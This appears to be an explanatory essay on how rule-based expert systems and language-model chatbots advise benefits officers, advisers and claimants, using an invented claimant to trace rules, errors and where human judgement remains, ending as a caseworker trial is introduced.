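# Expert systems as advisers: helping benefits and advice workers without replacing their judgement

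## How a computer gives advice on a benefits question

An expert system, or knowledge-based system, is a computer program that applies recorded specialist knowledge to the facts of a case and gives a conclusion or advice. Some of the best-known early examples, from the 1970s, were medical. By the 1980s researchers in Britain were writing expert systems for social security law, where the rules run to hundreds of pages and the people who apply them are mostly not lawyers. Language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, now do some of the same work by a different method. With either kind of program, how much of the judgement in a benefits case stays with the person using it depends on which parts of the work the program does.

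### The parts of a rule-based system

A rule-based expert system has a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, which applies them. It also needs a way to get the facts of the case from the user, and a working record of those facts and the engine's conclusions so far. Most systems also have an explanation facility, which prints how the program reached a result or why it needs a piece of information. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe this layout in *Methods for Generating Explanations* for MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections. They separate knowledge that holds for every case from facts about the patient at hand. This layout also suits benefits law, because when Parliament changes a rule, a programmer can replace that rule without changing the engine.

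The engine works by chaining, which means using the conclusion of one rule as a condition in another. Backward chaining starts from the thing to prove ("this person is entitled"), finds the rules that would prove it, then the rules that would prove their conditions, and asks the user when no rule can prove a condition. Forward chaining starts from the known facts and derives whatever follows. Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues, in *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*, used a backward-chaining program but thought forward chaining often suited advice work better. That makes sense, because a person who walks into an advice centre may not know which benefit to ask about.

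Supplementary Benefit was the British payment for people whose needs no other benefit covered. The Act governing it and its ten sets of regulations filled about 600 pages. The clerks who applied them had no formal legal training, and their official manual was about as long as the law.

### One rule and one claimant

Bench-Capon's *Support for Policy Makers*, a 1987 paper from Imperial College London, prints the rule for the short-term rate of Supplementary Benefit, which applied for a claimant's first twelve months. The rule comes from a prototype in the DHSS Demonstrator, a government-backed project on decision support in the social security department. The prototype was for the civil servants who design benefits rather than those who pay them, and it covered only single people without dependants. It is therefore simpler than a working system would be, but the mechanism is the same.

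A person is entitled to the short-term rate if and only if seven conditions all hold. The table shows how they apply to an invented claimant, Joan Pryce, who is 41, lives alone and has just lost her job in a bakery.

| Condition | Joan's facts | Holds? |
|---|---|---|
| Not both a woman and living with a partner | A woman, living alone | Yes |
| Aged 16 or over | 41 | Yes |
| No full-time job, or no requirement to register for work | No job | Yes |
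| Not in full-time education | Not studying | Yes |
| Capital under £2,500 | £900 in savings | Yes |
| Normally resident in Great Britain | Lives in Leeds | Yes |
| Resources under £25.70 a week | £8 a week | Yes |

(The printed rule gives the last figure as 2570, with no unit. £25.70 a week is the likely reading, because the paper puts the long-term rate at £32.70.)

The condition about partners fails only for a woman who lives with a partner. Joan lives alone, so she meets it. She has to meet only one of the two parts of the job condition, and she does so by having no job, whether or not she must register for work. The other five conditions are simple comparisons. Once all seven are met, the engine records a new fact, that Joan is entitled to benefit. This fact triggers another rule, which sets her benefit at her requirements minus her resources. If the regulations put her requirements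 at £25.70 a week, she receives £25.70 − £8.00 = £17.70.

If Joan were living with a partner, and her age, savings and income were unchanged, she would not be entitled to the benefit, because she would meet only six of the seven conditions the rule requires. A man with the same answers would still be entitled. The condition looks odd today, but Bench-Capon notes that the scheme went back to the Beveridge Report of 1942, which assumed that a married woman would always look to her husband for support.

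Bench-Capon's engine handled unanswered questions by keeping a range of possible values for each attribute. Age started at 0 to 137. When the user said the person was of pensionable age, the range shrank to 60 to 137, and when the user added that the person was male, it shrank to 65 to 137. If nobody had said whether Joan lived with a partner, her entitlement would stay undecided. The user could then run a "which" query, which lists the further facts that would fix an attribute at a chosen value. For Joan, it would list only that she is not living with a partner, which would be more useful to someone preparing her claim than a yes or no.

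The prototype had about 130 such rules, equivalent to some 1,500 simple if-then clauses. Nobody can follow the reasoning by eye at that size, so the explanation facility matters. *Knowledge Based Systems*, a 1996 teaching page from the University of Calgary, reproduces a session with a backward-chaining program for the same benefit. The claimant, Peter, is 23, unemployed and not studying. The program never asks whether he lives with a partner, because he is male and the answer could not matter. It does ask about his savings, which are £2,600, and then prints that it cannot confirm his entitlement. When the user types "why", the screen shows the full rule and marks the condition that failed, which is that Peter must count as needing financial help. A second "why" shows the capital limit, and a third shows that 2,600 is not less than 2,500. The trace stops there because "less than" is built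 into the programming language and has no rule behind it.

MYCIN had a companion command, HOW, for asking where an established fact came from. In the sample session that Scott and colleagues print, a doctor uses it on a laboratory result and gets the reply "You said so", with the number of the question. This kind of trace is only as reliable as the answers the user entered.

### Who decides that Joan has a partner

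Joan's result depended on one entry, and the program did not check whether that entry was true. Suppose a friend, Alan, took her spare room in March. He pays half the rent, they eat together most evenings, he keeps his own bank account, and he is away some weekends. The engine needs "true" or "false" for living with a partner, so a person has to weigh the arrangement and pick one. The engine then works out the result mechanically from that answer.

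Bench-Capon (1989), in *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems*, sorts the questions that reach an adjudicator by what it takes to answer them. The adjudicator can find out whether a claimant is present in Great Britain, and can infer the claimant's age from a birth certificate. But the law also accepted a late claim if the claimant had "good cause" for the delay, and no document settles that. Past cases established that being confined to the house by sickness was good cause, unless the claimant lived with someone who could reasonably be expected to send the claim in. A twelve-year-old might be expected to post a letter and a three-year-old might not, but the answer for a six-year-old is unclear. Programmers can add rules drawn from case law and official guidance, but these settle only the situations that somebody has foreseen. The user must judge the rest, including the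 case of the six-year-old and the question of Alan's tenancy.

People who build these systems have long made this division. In *A web-based Revolution in Australian Public Administration*, Dayal and Johnson (2000) wrote, "Logical intricacy can be reliably automated. Judgements cannot." Both worked for SoftLaw, a rule-based systems firm, so conceding the point about judgements went against their commercial interest. But this limit did not worry them. They argued that deciding whether a phrase fits a situation is a general human skill, and that on-screen explanations, precedents and examples can support it. That seems right for an official with time to read them, but it is less clear for Joan, whose money depends on the meaning of "partner" and who has no experience of how the department interprets the word.

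The people who write the rules also make judgements, which the user is less likely to notice. Bench-Capon and colleagues had to make one about the definition of full-time paid work. The regulation set a threshold of 35 hours a week, with exceptions, and one exception covered certain self-employed people "working within the meaning of" the provision it was an exception to. Read literally, the definition refers to itself, and a program that follows it loops for ever. The team concluded that the phrase must mean only the 35-hour test in that place but the whole provision in another, so they wrote two separate terms into the program. A clerk using the finished system would not see either choice. Two people new to the work had written the first version in about two months, without expert legal help. It had some 450 clauses and covered roughly 90 per cent of the relevant law, but the team said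 a system for real use would need far more care over accuracy.

### Answering from documents instead of rules

A retrieval-based assistant combines a search step with a language model, a program that produces text from patterns in a vast quantity of earlier text. It fetches passages from chosen sources and then answers from them, usually with citations, rather than applying a rule for Joan's case. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) is the builders' account of one such assistant, which answers questions from the guidance on the British government's website.

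Software does much of the work before anyone asks a question. It filters out pages likely to contain personal data, splits the rest into sections by heading, and converts each section into a list of numbers representing its meaning. In October 2025, about 100,000 pages yielded roughly 700,000 sections, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's official record of the tool.

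A present-day Joan might type that a friend has moved in and ask whether this affects her benefit. A filter checks her message for abuse and for details such as phone numbers. The model then classifies it, for instance as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that published guidance can answer. If guidance can answer it, the software turns her question into numbers too and finds the sections closest to it in meaning, so "my friend has moved in" can match a page headed "changes in your circumstances" even though they share almost no words. The software also weights documents by type to rank current and relevant material higher. The model drafts a reply, with instructions to use only those sections, and cites the pages. A language model then checks the draft before Joan sees it.

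If the guidance covers only part of Joan's question, she should get a partial answer and be told that it is incomplete. If the question is out of scope, she should get no answer, which the builders say they prefer to a misleading one. They also say that the tool cannot fulfil requests for advice and is meant to offer another way forward instead. So if Joan asks whether she ought to declare Alan as a partner, she may get an account of the rules and a link, but the judgement is left to her, much as the 1987 program would have left it. The official record goes further and states that "No decisions are made or assisted by the tool." That is accurate about the department's decisions, but it is hard to see what the tool is for if it does not help Joan decide what to put on the form.

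These tools are now reaching the general public. DSIT described a four-week test of the assistant with at most 2,000 users, and by May 2026 the Government Digital Service was opening the assistant to everyone with the GOV.UK app. The US federal government launched America.gov in September 2026. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits and eligibility, but at launch it could not file an application (The News International, *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services*, 2026).

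### How the mistakes differ

When a rule base gives a wrong answer, the fault is in a rule or in a fact that somebody typed. If the government raises the capital limit and nobody updates the £2,500 figure, every claimant with savings between the old and new limits is wrongly refused until someone does. A missing rule can have a similar effect, because backward-chaining programs of this type commonly treat anything they can't prove as false. These errors repeat across thousands of cases, but a person can follow the trace to the faulty line and correct it for everybody with one edit.

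A retrieval-based assistant can fail in more places. The search may return the wrong section or an outdated one. Even when it returns the right section, the draft may omit an exception or add a condition that the section does not contain. The government's guidance page, *About GOV.UK Chat*, warns that AI tools can confidently provide false information and tells users to double-check. Citations make checking easier, but a link shows only which page the model drew on. The reader still has to work out whether the answer follows from that page, and checking a page about savings will not reveal that the answer should have mentioned partners.

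Giving the model the complete rules does not remove the problem either. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave language models the full text of rules of the form "A applies unless B, unless C" and tested them on individual cases. The researchers' company, Aethis, has its own rule engine, and the engine's perfect score measures agreement with the formal rules written for the benchmark, so the comparison between engine and models is not neutral. The models' own results are more informative. Leading models made no mistakes on 43 scenarios about English-language requirements, which had several alternative routes to qualifying. On an invented law for certifying spacecraft, with many exceptions to exceptions, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right in March 2026. The researchers reran its seven failures ten times each, and it got none of the 70 attempts right. In those March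 tests, all the models' errors were rejections of cases that qualified. With a prompt designed to correct this, 20 cases that did not qualify were passed, and accuracy fell from 90 to 65 per cent.

So a language model's mistakes can be as systematic as a bad rule's. More surprisingly, most of those failures had disappeared by April, under the same model name and with no announced new version. Stronger models have come out since, and they would probably have little trouble with a rule as flat as Joan's. The change was an improvement, but an office that had tested its assistant in March would have been using something different in April without knowing it, whereas a rule base gives new answers only when someone edits the rules or the engine.

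The explanations also differ. The trace in Peter's case records the steps that produced the refusal, whereas a language model writes its explanation as further text, which can sound complete without being legally sound. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025) provide some indirect evidence of how easily people miss such faults in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*. They used a logic solver to compare the agency's stated reasons in 50 appeal cases from CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, with the regulations. The solver found breaches of the legal requirements in explanations that looked reasonable or complete to human readers. These explanations came from official notices, not chatbots, and a faulty explanation did not prove that the decision was wrong.

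Some builders now combine the two methods. *PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes an assistant for workers in behavioural health organisations. A language model, GPT-4, picks out details such as age, monthly income and savings, and hand-written formulas then assess eligibility for benefits, because the model alone might give outdated or incorrect information. This looks sensible for age and savings. If the design were extended to living arrangements, though, the model would have to turn a paragraph about Alan into "true" or "false". A person answered that question when using the older program, but here the model could answer it before the person knew it had come up.

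### Who is using the system

The effect of a system's answer depends on who receives it. A deciding officer is an official with legal power to grant or refuse a benefit. An adviser is a caseworker, charity worker or volunteer who helps a person claim but does not decide the claim. A claimant, the person whose benefit is at stake, may also use a system alone.

Bench-Capon and colleagues saw early on that officers and advisers need different systems even when the law is the same. An officer's system must include the detailed procedures and local guidelines for assessing a claim. An adviser's system can leave out much of that detail but must cover more of the law. It also needs information that no statute contains, such as the department's current attitude on disputed points, the kinds of claim that have succeeded, and the current claim's chances. Officers and advisers may also have to apply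 the same words differently. For example, one regulation excused people from having to be available for employment if they were caring for a "severely disabled" person. An officer could check this in a file, because the official manual defined the phrase by entitlement to certain other payments. An adviser might have no access to the file and would have to find out some other way.

The same team sketched a system for officers in which the clerk, rather than the program, assesses the claim. The program compares the clerk's assessment with the rules and flags any disagreement for the clerk to resolve. It uses the rules of an ordinary expert system, but the clerk reaches a conclusion before seeing the program's.

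Some systems were intended for claimants to use without an adviser. In March 1982 a minister told Parliament that the social security department was developing an experimental microcomputer on which members of the public could check their possible entitlement to several benefits. The expected cost was about £80,000, excluding staff time (Hansard, 1982). Dayal and Johnson later made the fullest case for this approach. They argued that people feel powerless in front of an agency that knows rules they do not, and that software can let them apply those rules without learning them. They also did not think officials set a high standard to beat. Based on their clients' file audits, they said that an agency with only a quarter of its initial decisions wrong was doing well. This is a supplier's generalisation, and they did not provide the audits.

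Claimants do have the advantage of knowing their own circumstances. As Bench-Capon pointed out in 1989, a person using a system on their own behalf knows their own age, while an official must see the certificate. Joan likewise knows more about Alan than any officer will, but she does not know how officers and tribunals have treated arrangements like hers, and nobody is there to query her answer. If an officer wrongly refuses her, she can challenge the decision, and an adviser who doubts a result can ring the department. But if she reads at home that she does not qualify, she may never claim, and no office will have a record that she asked.

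## The case for assisting, and the point at which it becomes replacing

*Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems* (Sherman, Sieghart and colleagues, 1989) argues that expert systems work best as knowledgeable assistants to a human expert, and cites with approval a Japanese name for them, "Job Assistant System". The book, published by the Council for Science and Society, a British charity, examines the likely effects of expert systems on the public. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of artificial intelligence, chaired the working party that wrote it, whose nine members included AI researchers and lay people.

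The journalist David Tebbutt turned this preference into a standard in *Expert systems present a moral maze* (1989), written for computer dealers. He imagined a social security official using a program to find a way through the regulations, and a Citizens Advice worker using one that prompts them to ask a client the right questions. He concluded that any good expert system "guides and assists humans without removing their autonomy and responsibility". The wording is his, not the working party's, and he defined neither autonomy nor responsibility. Autonomy can be taken as the user's real ability to reach and act on a conclusion of their own. Responsibility is being the person who must make the judgement and can fairly be blamed or credited for it. An office can take away an official's autonomy and still leave them responsible, which is bad for the official and doesn't help the claimant.

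### What the working party left open

The best reason for keeping a person in charge is that a system can fail in five ways, according to Tebbutt's paraphrase of the working party's list. The stored information may be wrong, or the rules for processing it may be unreliable. The user may understand a term differently from the way it is used in the program. An unexpected input may cause the program to go wrong. The people affected by the program's conclusions may not share the values built into it.

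A programmer can find many wrong facts and bad rules by testing. A disagreement over what "partner" means usually appears only when someone like Joan describes her living arrangements. A clash of values may never appear as an error. The 1987 rule that refused a woman with a partner and paid a man in the same position would have passed any test of accuracy, because it stated the law correctly.

All this supports keeping a human adviser only if the adviser can see the fault. Some systems let the user see the chain of reasoning. John Nicholls, an Oxford computer scientist and one of three reviewers of the book for the *Knowledge Engineering Review* (Ravetz, Neale and colleagues, *Book reviews*, 1990), thought that few users would be able to evaluate it and that it would merely make the system look more correct. He was perhaps too pessimistic about short chains, since anyone can check that £2,600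 is not less than £2,500. His worry seems right for long chains, or for ones that depend on a legal term.

Richard Thomas of Leeds University found a different gap, in the treatment of knowledgeable assistants. He was encouraged to read about them on page 5 but "did not feel much wiser about this aspect by the end". He wanted the working party to compare systems in law with systems in the armed forces, because together they ranged from job assistants to autonomous decision makers. He also wanted it to rule out safety-critical uses. The working party had said it was pleasantly surprised to find few dangerous applications, and Thomas replied that time would tell, as it had with asbestos and high-rise flats.

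The third reviewer, Jim Hawkins, worked in industry and complained that the book covered only systems the public would meet. He asked what would happen inside firms if workers could use a system to make decisions they had once referred to a manager. That is a useful correction to Tebbutt's framing, because a system can also give people autonomy they did not have. With a good program, a volunteer adviser who would once have passed every question about capital to a specialist might answer some of them alone.

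The book ended with thirteen recommendations, including education, socially desirable applications, industry standards and codes of practice. Tebbutt (1988) reports in *Will we let expert systems into our lives?* that the working party also wanted legislation to ensure that nobody was misled about the nature of a system open to the public. Nicholls found some of the recommendations too tentative, too vague or impractical, and he feared that people would ignore the good ones in the rush to install new systems. The working party had raised a related fear when, writing as a "social critic", it warned against accepting a system's advice uncritically. But nobody had yet set out how to tell when a system had stopped assisting advisers and started replacing them.

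### Builders who left the judgement to people

Some people building systems for social security had already decided how much those systems should do. In the DHSS Demonstrator, the prototype containing Joan's rule was meant for policy makers, who work out what the law should be and instruct the lawyers who draft it.

Bench-Capon divided their work into six stages. They confirm that a problem exists, work out exactly whom it affects, revise any mistaken theory about how people behave, think up solutions, explore the consequences of each, and specify the chosen one for the drafters. A logical model of the law is most obviously useful for exploring consequences. If the law paid a retirement pension to everyone over a certain age, the model could show that people in full-time jobs would get it too. Somebody would still have to choose whether to disqualify anyone who works, limit the hours they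 can work, or reduce the pension as their earnings rise. The team did not intend to build a system to do the whole task, which Bench-Capon called "both unrealistic and undesirable".

Full automation was unrealistic in 1987 because programs could not handle the politics, statistics and guesses about behaviour that the work involves. Language models can now discuss all of these, so that reason is weaker. Full automation was also undesirable, for a reason that better software does not change. People must be held accountable for the work, meaning that they must explain their decisions to someone who can question them and impose consequences.

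IBM had put the point about accountability more bluntly in a 1979 presentation slide, reproduced in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023): a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. The conclusion does not quite follow, because a department can answer for the results of a program it has installed, just as it answers for a misprint in a table of benefit rates. Somebody must answer for each decision, but a person may not have to make each one. Subtracting Joan's £8 from £25.70 is a tedious decision with clear and consistent criteria, and the same article accepts that computers can usefully take over decisions of that kind.

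Researchers at Erasmus University in Rotterdam also chose to give advice rather than decisions, but as a temporary measure. Their project, JURICAS, produced a prototype in 1982 and later a series of programs that advised lawyers on particular subjects. De Mulder, van Noortwijk and colleagues argued in *Knowledge Systems and Law* that true legal expert systems were not yet possible, because lawyers lacked empirical knowledge of how the law works in practice. They considered advice systems the best alternative until research filled that gap. The user remained responsible, and the program made sure they examined every relevant criterion.

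Two lawyers at a Dutch social security service wrote their own JURICAS system to help process requests for benefit. According to van der Wees (1992), in *Juricas*, it went into use in May 1991, and people using the project's published packages could not change the program. JURICAS's makers recommended the format to legal authors as an ideal way to convey their opinions. An official could therefore be responsible for a decision when another lawyer's opinions had fixed both the questions and the possible answers. Van Noortwijk and De Mulder (2022) later wrote in *The Coming of Age of Legal Technology* that the system's authors had pre-programmed all the resulting decisions. The official could presumably still reject the advice. But stating that the user remains responsible establishes who will be blamed without showing much about what that person can do.

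In *What does it mean to provide decision support*, a paper about medicine, Richard, Mayag and colleagues (2020) asked how to help an expert who is competent and whom others hold responsible. They distinguished three approaches, each suited to a different situation. "Conformist" support steers users towards an agreed standard, which suits places where training is poor and a health authority needs doctors to work alike. "Objectivist" support gives the result of a method that clearly outperforms human experts, as they believe some programs do in detecting eye disease. For an ordinary consultation with a competent doctor, they recommend "adjustive" support, in which the system finds the patient data the doctor needs at that moment and leaves the interpretation to the doctor.

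The idea came from watching endocrinologists, who treat hormone disorders, at Lyon's public hospitals. From these observations and more than 12,000 logged events, the researchers concluded that doctors spent more time searching for facts about a patient than analysing them. A program that suggested diagnoses would therefore have helped with the less time-consuming part of their work.

No single one of these approaches suits all benefits work. An office has good reason to make every officer apply the same capital limit, which calls for conformist support, but the same claim may depend on an unusual family arrangement that the officer has to interpret. Richard and colleagues overstate their case when they say that adjustive support removes the problem of responsibility. Their system would learn what to display from doctors' past searches, so it could leave out a test result that doctors seldom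 look for, and a doctor cannot interpret a result they never see. The Lyon work covered only one specialty, and it was an analysis of how doctors work rather than a trial of the finished tool.

### Joan's £1,800

Van Noortwijk and De Mulder distinguish decision support, which leaves the decision to the user, from programmed decision-making, in which the system decides. Most real designs fall between a reference book and a program that refuses claims automatically, and a single case shows how much the user's job changes between those extremes.

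Suppose Joan's aunt pays £1,800 into Joan's bank account. Joan tells the benefits officer that it was a gift, then adds that her aunt wants her to spend it on a headstone for Joan's grandmother. Joan already had £900, so the account now holds £2,700. The 1987 rule sets the capital limit at £2,500. If the money is Joan's, she gets nothing. If she is only looking after it for her aunt, her capital is still £900 and she gets £17.70 a week. The printed rule takes capital as a single number and has no condition about whose money it is, so someone or something has to decide that before the rule can be applied.

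| Role of the system | What it does about the £1,800 | What the officer still does |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies information | Shows the payment, the capital rule and past decisions about money held for other people | Decides what the facts are and what follows |
| Prompts questions | Asks what the money was for and whether anyone else has a claim on it | Gets the answers, weighs them and decides |
| Criticises a draft | After the officer writes "entitled, capital £900", points out that the bank statement shows £2,700 | Defends or changes a conclusion already reached |
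| Recommends | Displays "refuse, capital over limit" when the officer opens the file | Accepts the answer or finds grounds to reject it |
| Decides unless stopped | Schedules a refusal letter for Friday | Notices the problem before Friday |
| Decides | Sends the refusal | Nothing, unless Joan challenges it |

Even the two mildest roles affect the result. A system that displays the payment but omits Joan's explanation makes a refusal more likely without recommending anything. A list of questions can do the same if it leaves out other people's money, because an officer who has completed the list tends to feel that the inquiry is complete.

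The biggest change comes when the program moves from criticising an officer's draft decision to recommending a decision itself. It may use the same rules for both, but the officer no longer reaches a conclusion first. When officers write the draft, they have to decide whose money it is, and can then compare their reasoning with the program's objection. If they instead see "refuse" on opening the file, they start with an answer and have to find a reason to doubt it.

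In the early 1980s Perry Miller, a doctor and computer scientist at Yale, built ATTENDING, a medical system that criticised its user's plans. An anaesthetist entered a plan for a patient, and the program commented on the plan's risks and on the alternatives. Bench-Capon and colleagues sketched much the same arrangement for benefits clerks. Its main drawback is the extra work, since the officer has to assess the whole claim and then deal with objections. It also gives no protection when the officer and the program make the same mistake, because the program then raises no objection. And if managers count every unresolved objection against the officer, officers will soon learn to write drafts that the program accepts.

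When a system's decision takes effect unless an officer stops it, the officer becomes a monitor. Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies*, described how automation had already moved machine operators from manual control to monitoring, planning and dealing with faults. An officer who was ill on Thursday would approve Friday's letter by default, so Joan's refusal would have an official's name on it even though no official had considered the headstone.

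### How to tell when advice has become the decision

The table describes designs, but an office can use a system in ways its builders never intended. If an officer has only three minutes for each claim, a system that recommends will in effect decide. This is substitution in practice, because the users of a formally advisory system cannot, or do not, depart from its recommendations.

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls such arrangements "quasi-automation" and looks at three of them. The driver of a partly self-driving car needs around ten seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 to regain adequate control, which is too long in many emergencies. European border guards have on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Facebook's moderators had a few seconds for each item and little training. Wagner also argues that police officers act on nearly every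 lead from software that screens airline passengers. He gives the plausible reason that each search also tests the software, so an officer who skips one spoils the test, but the evidence for this claim is thinner and rests partly on conversations with people who know the work.

From these cases he draws seven criteria. They concern the operator's time, qualifications, legal liability, support, access to information and authority to change the result, and whether the operator has to adapt to the system or the other way round. Most of them carry over to benefits work, where they come down to five questions about whether the user could conclude otherwise:

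- Does the user have the knowledge? Joan's officer must know that money held for someone else may not count as Joan's.
- Is there time? Ringing the aunt and noting what she says could take twenty minutes.
- Does the user have the information? The file must contain Joan's explanation as well as her bank balance.
- Does the user have the authority? The officer must be able to record "entitled" without asking permission.
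- Is the user free from penalty? Disagreeing with the system must not cost the officer a performance target or an awkward meeting, if agreeing costs nothing.

A single "no" can be enough for the system to replace the officer's judgement. An officer who knows the law, has plenty of time and has read the aunt's letter will still refuse Joan if only a manager can change the result and the manager never does. Wagner and colleagues (2025) suggest checking people's authority by looking at the options they are given. If the screen offers only "confirm" and "refer", the officer cannot pay Joan, even if the job description allows it.

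Wagner also proposes monitoring how often people disagree with the machine. If they almost never do, he thinks their agency is probably insufficient. This is a useful warning sign, but it can mislead. Officers should agree nearly every time with a program that is nearly always right, so it is better to measure how often they depart from it when it is wrong. Frequent disagreement does not prove that a system is helping, either. Richard and colleagues report studies in which doctors overrode between 54 and 91 per cent of recommendations. Those doctors kept their autonomy, but the systems interrupted them and gave them little help.

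Liability makes the problem worse. According to Wagner, the more legal blame an operator carries for failures, the more likely the organisation is to keep the operator there to absorb it. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe the wider practice of inserting technology into a decision in a way that obscures who is morally responsible for the result. They regard this as a wrong separate from any harm the decision does. In Joan's case, the officer could blame the recommendation, the department could blame the officer, and the supplier could point out that its product only gives advice.

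The same issues arise with human assistants. Dutch judges rely on legal assistants, and the Dutch judiciary's report *Partners in Crime* (Rechtspraak, 2011) begins with the question of how a judge can draw on another person's knowledge and "himself retain final responsibility for the decision". A judge can at least ask the assistant what was left out and why. Fox (1990), in *Safe expert systems*, wanted decision systems to allow similar scrutiny, so that a supervisor could examine the options, data, assumptions and conclusions, establish the reasons for an error afterwards and, where practical, take overriding control. Showing Joan's officer the assumption "all money in the account belongs to the claimant" would do more for the officer's autonomy than showing the arithmetic.

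### The case for letting the rule decide

There are serious reasons to doubt that the officer's judgement is worth protecting. Two officers can hear the same story about a headstone and reach opposite conclusions, and Joan has no say in which of them gets her file. Dayal and Johnson believed that agencies with a quarter of their initial decisions wrong were doing well. If they were even roughly right, officers make many mistakes when they use their own judgement.

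*DISXPERT* was a rule-based system for referring people on disability benefits to services that help them return to work. Its builders wanted to help caseworkers reach unbiased and consistent decisions, and they reported results after three years of use. The caseworkers were paraprofessionals, people without full professional training, so narrowing the room for personal judgement was part of the help. Richard and colleagues accept a similar argument for clinics where training is poor, citing a study in Ghana that reported fewer complications and deaths after such a system was introduced.

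Individual judgement also takes time, and an officer who spends twenty minutes on the phone to Joan's aunt is keeping other claimants waiting. Dutch government agencies use rule-based systems to make legal decisions in bulk. *Rule-Based Systems for Decision Support and Decision-Making in Dutch Legal Practice* credits such systems with gains in efficiency but warns that they can seriously damage people's rights. A country that wants every claim judged individually has to pay for enough staff or accept delays, which are a hardship for someone with no income.

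The evidence that most challenges professional judgement comes from psychology. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of using information such as test scores and past behaviour to predict an outcome, such as whether a patient will relapse. In one, a professional judges the information, and in the other, a formula combines it using fixed weights. In nearly all of the twenty or so studies Meehl found, the formula did at least as well as the professional. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and professionals in 6 to 16 per cent.

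Researchers have applied the same approach to law, using a method that Van Noortwijk and De Mulder describe. The researcher picks a legal question with a yes-or-no answer, collects past rulings on it, records which factors were present in each case, and calculates how strongly each factor is associated with the outcome. The researcher then uses these weights to predict the outcome of a new case, and can test the method by predicting each old case from all the others. In a Dutch study of custody and access disputes, this method correctly predicted up to 96 per cent of the rulings.

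The usual defence of human judgement is that people notice exceptions. Meehl himself gave the standard example, in which a formula predicts with high confidence that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Fox cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that experts know when to make exceptions to general rules. However, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that people who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, and do worse than if they had followed it. If the same is true of benefits work, the freedom Tebbutt wanted to protect makes decisions less accurate.

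The studies compare ways of combining information once somebody has collected and recorded it. In Joan's claim, that means adding £1,800 to £900 and comparing the total with £2,500, and nobody thinks an officer should do that by instinct. The hard part is deciding first whether the £1,800 is hers, and a formula that takes "capital" as an input cannot decide that. No later event will show whose money it was, in the way that a patient's relapse shows whether a prediction was right. The Dutch custody study had rulings to check against, but a ruling shows only what a court decided, so a method that predicts rulings well will reproduce any mistakes the courts regularly make. Van Noortwijk and De Mulder add that law has to keep up with changes in society, which sometimes requires a decision unlike the earlier ones. They oppose handing legal decisions to computers for the foreseeable future.

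These replies protect less of the officer's judgement than they may seem to. If headstone money comes up often enough, the department can write a rule for it, and claimants with the same facts will then get the same answer. A policy maker then exercises the judgement once, in writing, where Parliament and the courts can examine it, which may well be more accountable than hundreds of officers each doing it privately. The case for leaving a question to the officer is good where the facts vary too much for anyone to write a sensible rule in advance, and it weakens as the same question recurs.

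### When the adviser and the claimant disagree

Tebbutt wanted systems to preserve the autonomy of "humans", but in his two examples these are an official and an advice worker, not the claimant they are helping. The working party did consider the claimant, at least indirectly, since one of the five failures it identified concerns people who are affected by a conclusion but do not share the values behind it.

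An officer's autonomy is valuable mainly for what it does for claimants. An officer who is free to depart from the program's advice can help a claimant whose situation the capital rule fits badly, but can also use that freedom against a claimant they dislike. Limiting officers' discretion may annoy them, but it wrongs nobody if claimants get fairer decisions as a result. Officers can fairly object, however, if they are still blamed for decisions they no longer control.

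Advisers are different, because many of the choices belong to the claimant. Suppose the department refuses Joan, and a program tells her adviser that challenges over money held for relatives seldom succeed. The adviser thinks about it, agrees and tells Joan that nothing can be done. The adviser had the knowledge, time, information and authority to disagree, and risked no penalty for doing so, so the program passes all five tests. But Joan has still lost a decision that was hers. She might have thought a small chance of £17.70 a week was worth a letter. To help her, the program should have given the adviser information to pass on, such as the odds, the reasons for them and the deadline.

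Conversely, the adviser may want to fight the case because a win would help other people, while Joan would rather lose the money than have an official question her aunt. Joan should decide, since she and her aunt will bear the consequences. But she can't require the adviser to be dishonest. If she asks the adviser to leave the £1,800 off the form, the adviser can refuse, and a system that warned the adviser about the omission would be helping the adviser act responsibly against Joan's wishes.

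When Joan uses a system at home, she can take as long as she likes, and nobody can overrule her or penalise her for ignoring the screen. But if she doesn't know that money held for someone else may not count, she will probably accept the program's "no".

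## A randomised trial of chatbot advice with benefits caseworkers

Researchers can measure how often advisers depart from bad advice if they know beforehand which advice is bad. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs in social services* with 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits. The caseworkers help people claim SNAP, the American food-assistance programme once called food stamps, which California runs as CalFresh. They cover a dozen or more programmes, and they advise claimants but do not decide claims.

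The trial grew out of a chatbot that Nava, a public benefit corporation, had built for caseworkers like these. One of the five researchers works at Nava. Giannella pointed out in Route Fifty's *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost* (2025) that public services were adopting many such tools but had few general ways to evaluate them. The usual method is to test the chatbot and report its score, which leaves out the person who reads the answer and passes it on.

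### Questions with known answers, advice of known quality

The team began by building a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. They took the topics from federal records of mistakes that state agencies made in SNAP cases between 2017 and 2022, such as disregarding income that a claimant had reported. GPT-4 drafted the questions, former SNAP quality-control auditors revised them, and two auditors confirmed each answer. The benchmark has 770 multiple-choice questions with four or five options each. The questions are deliberately hard, covering topics that government staff with more training get wrong.

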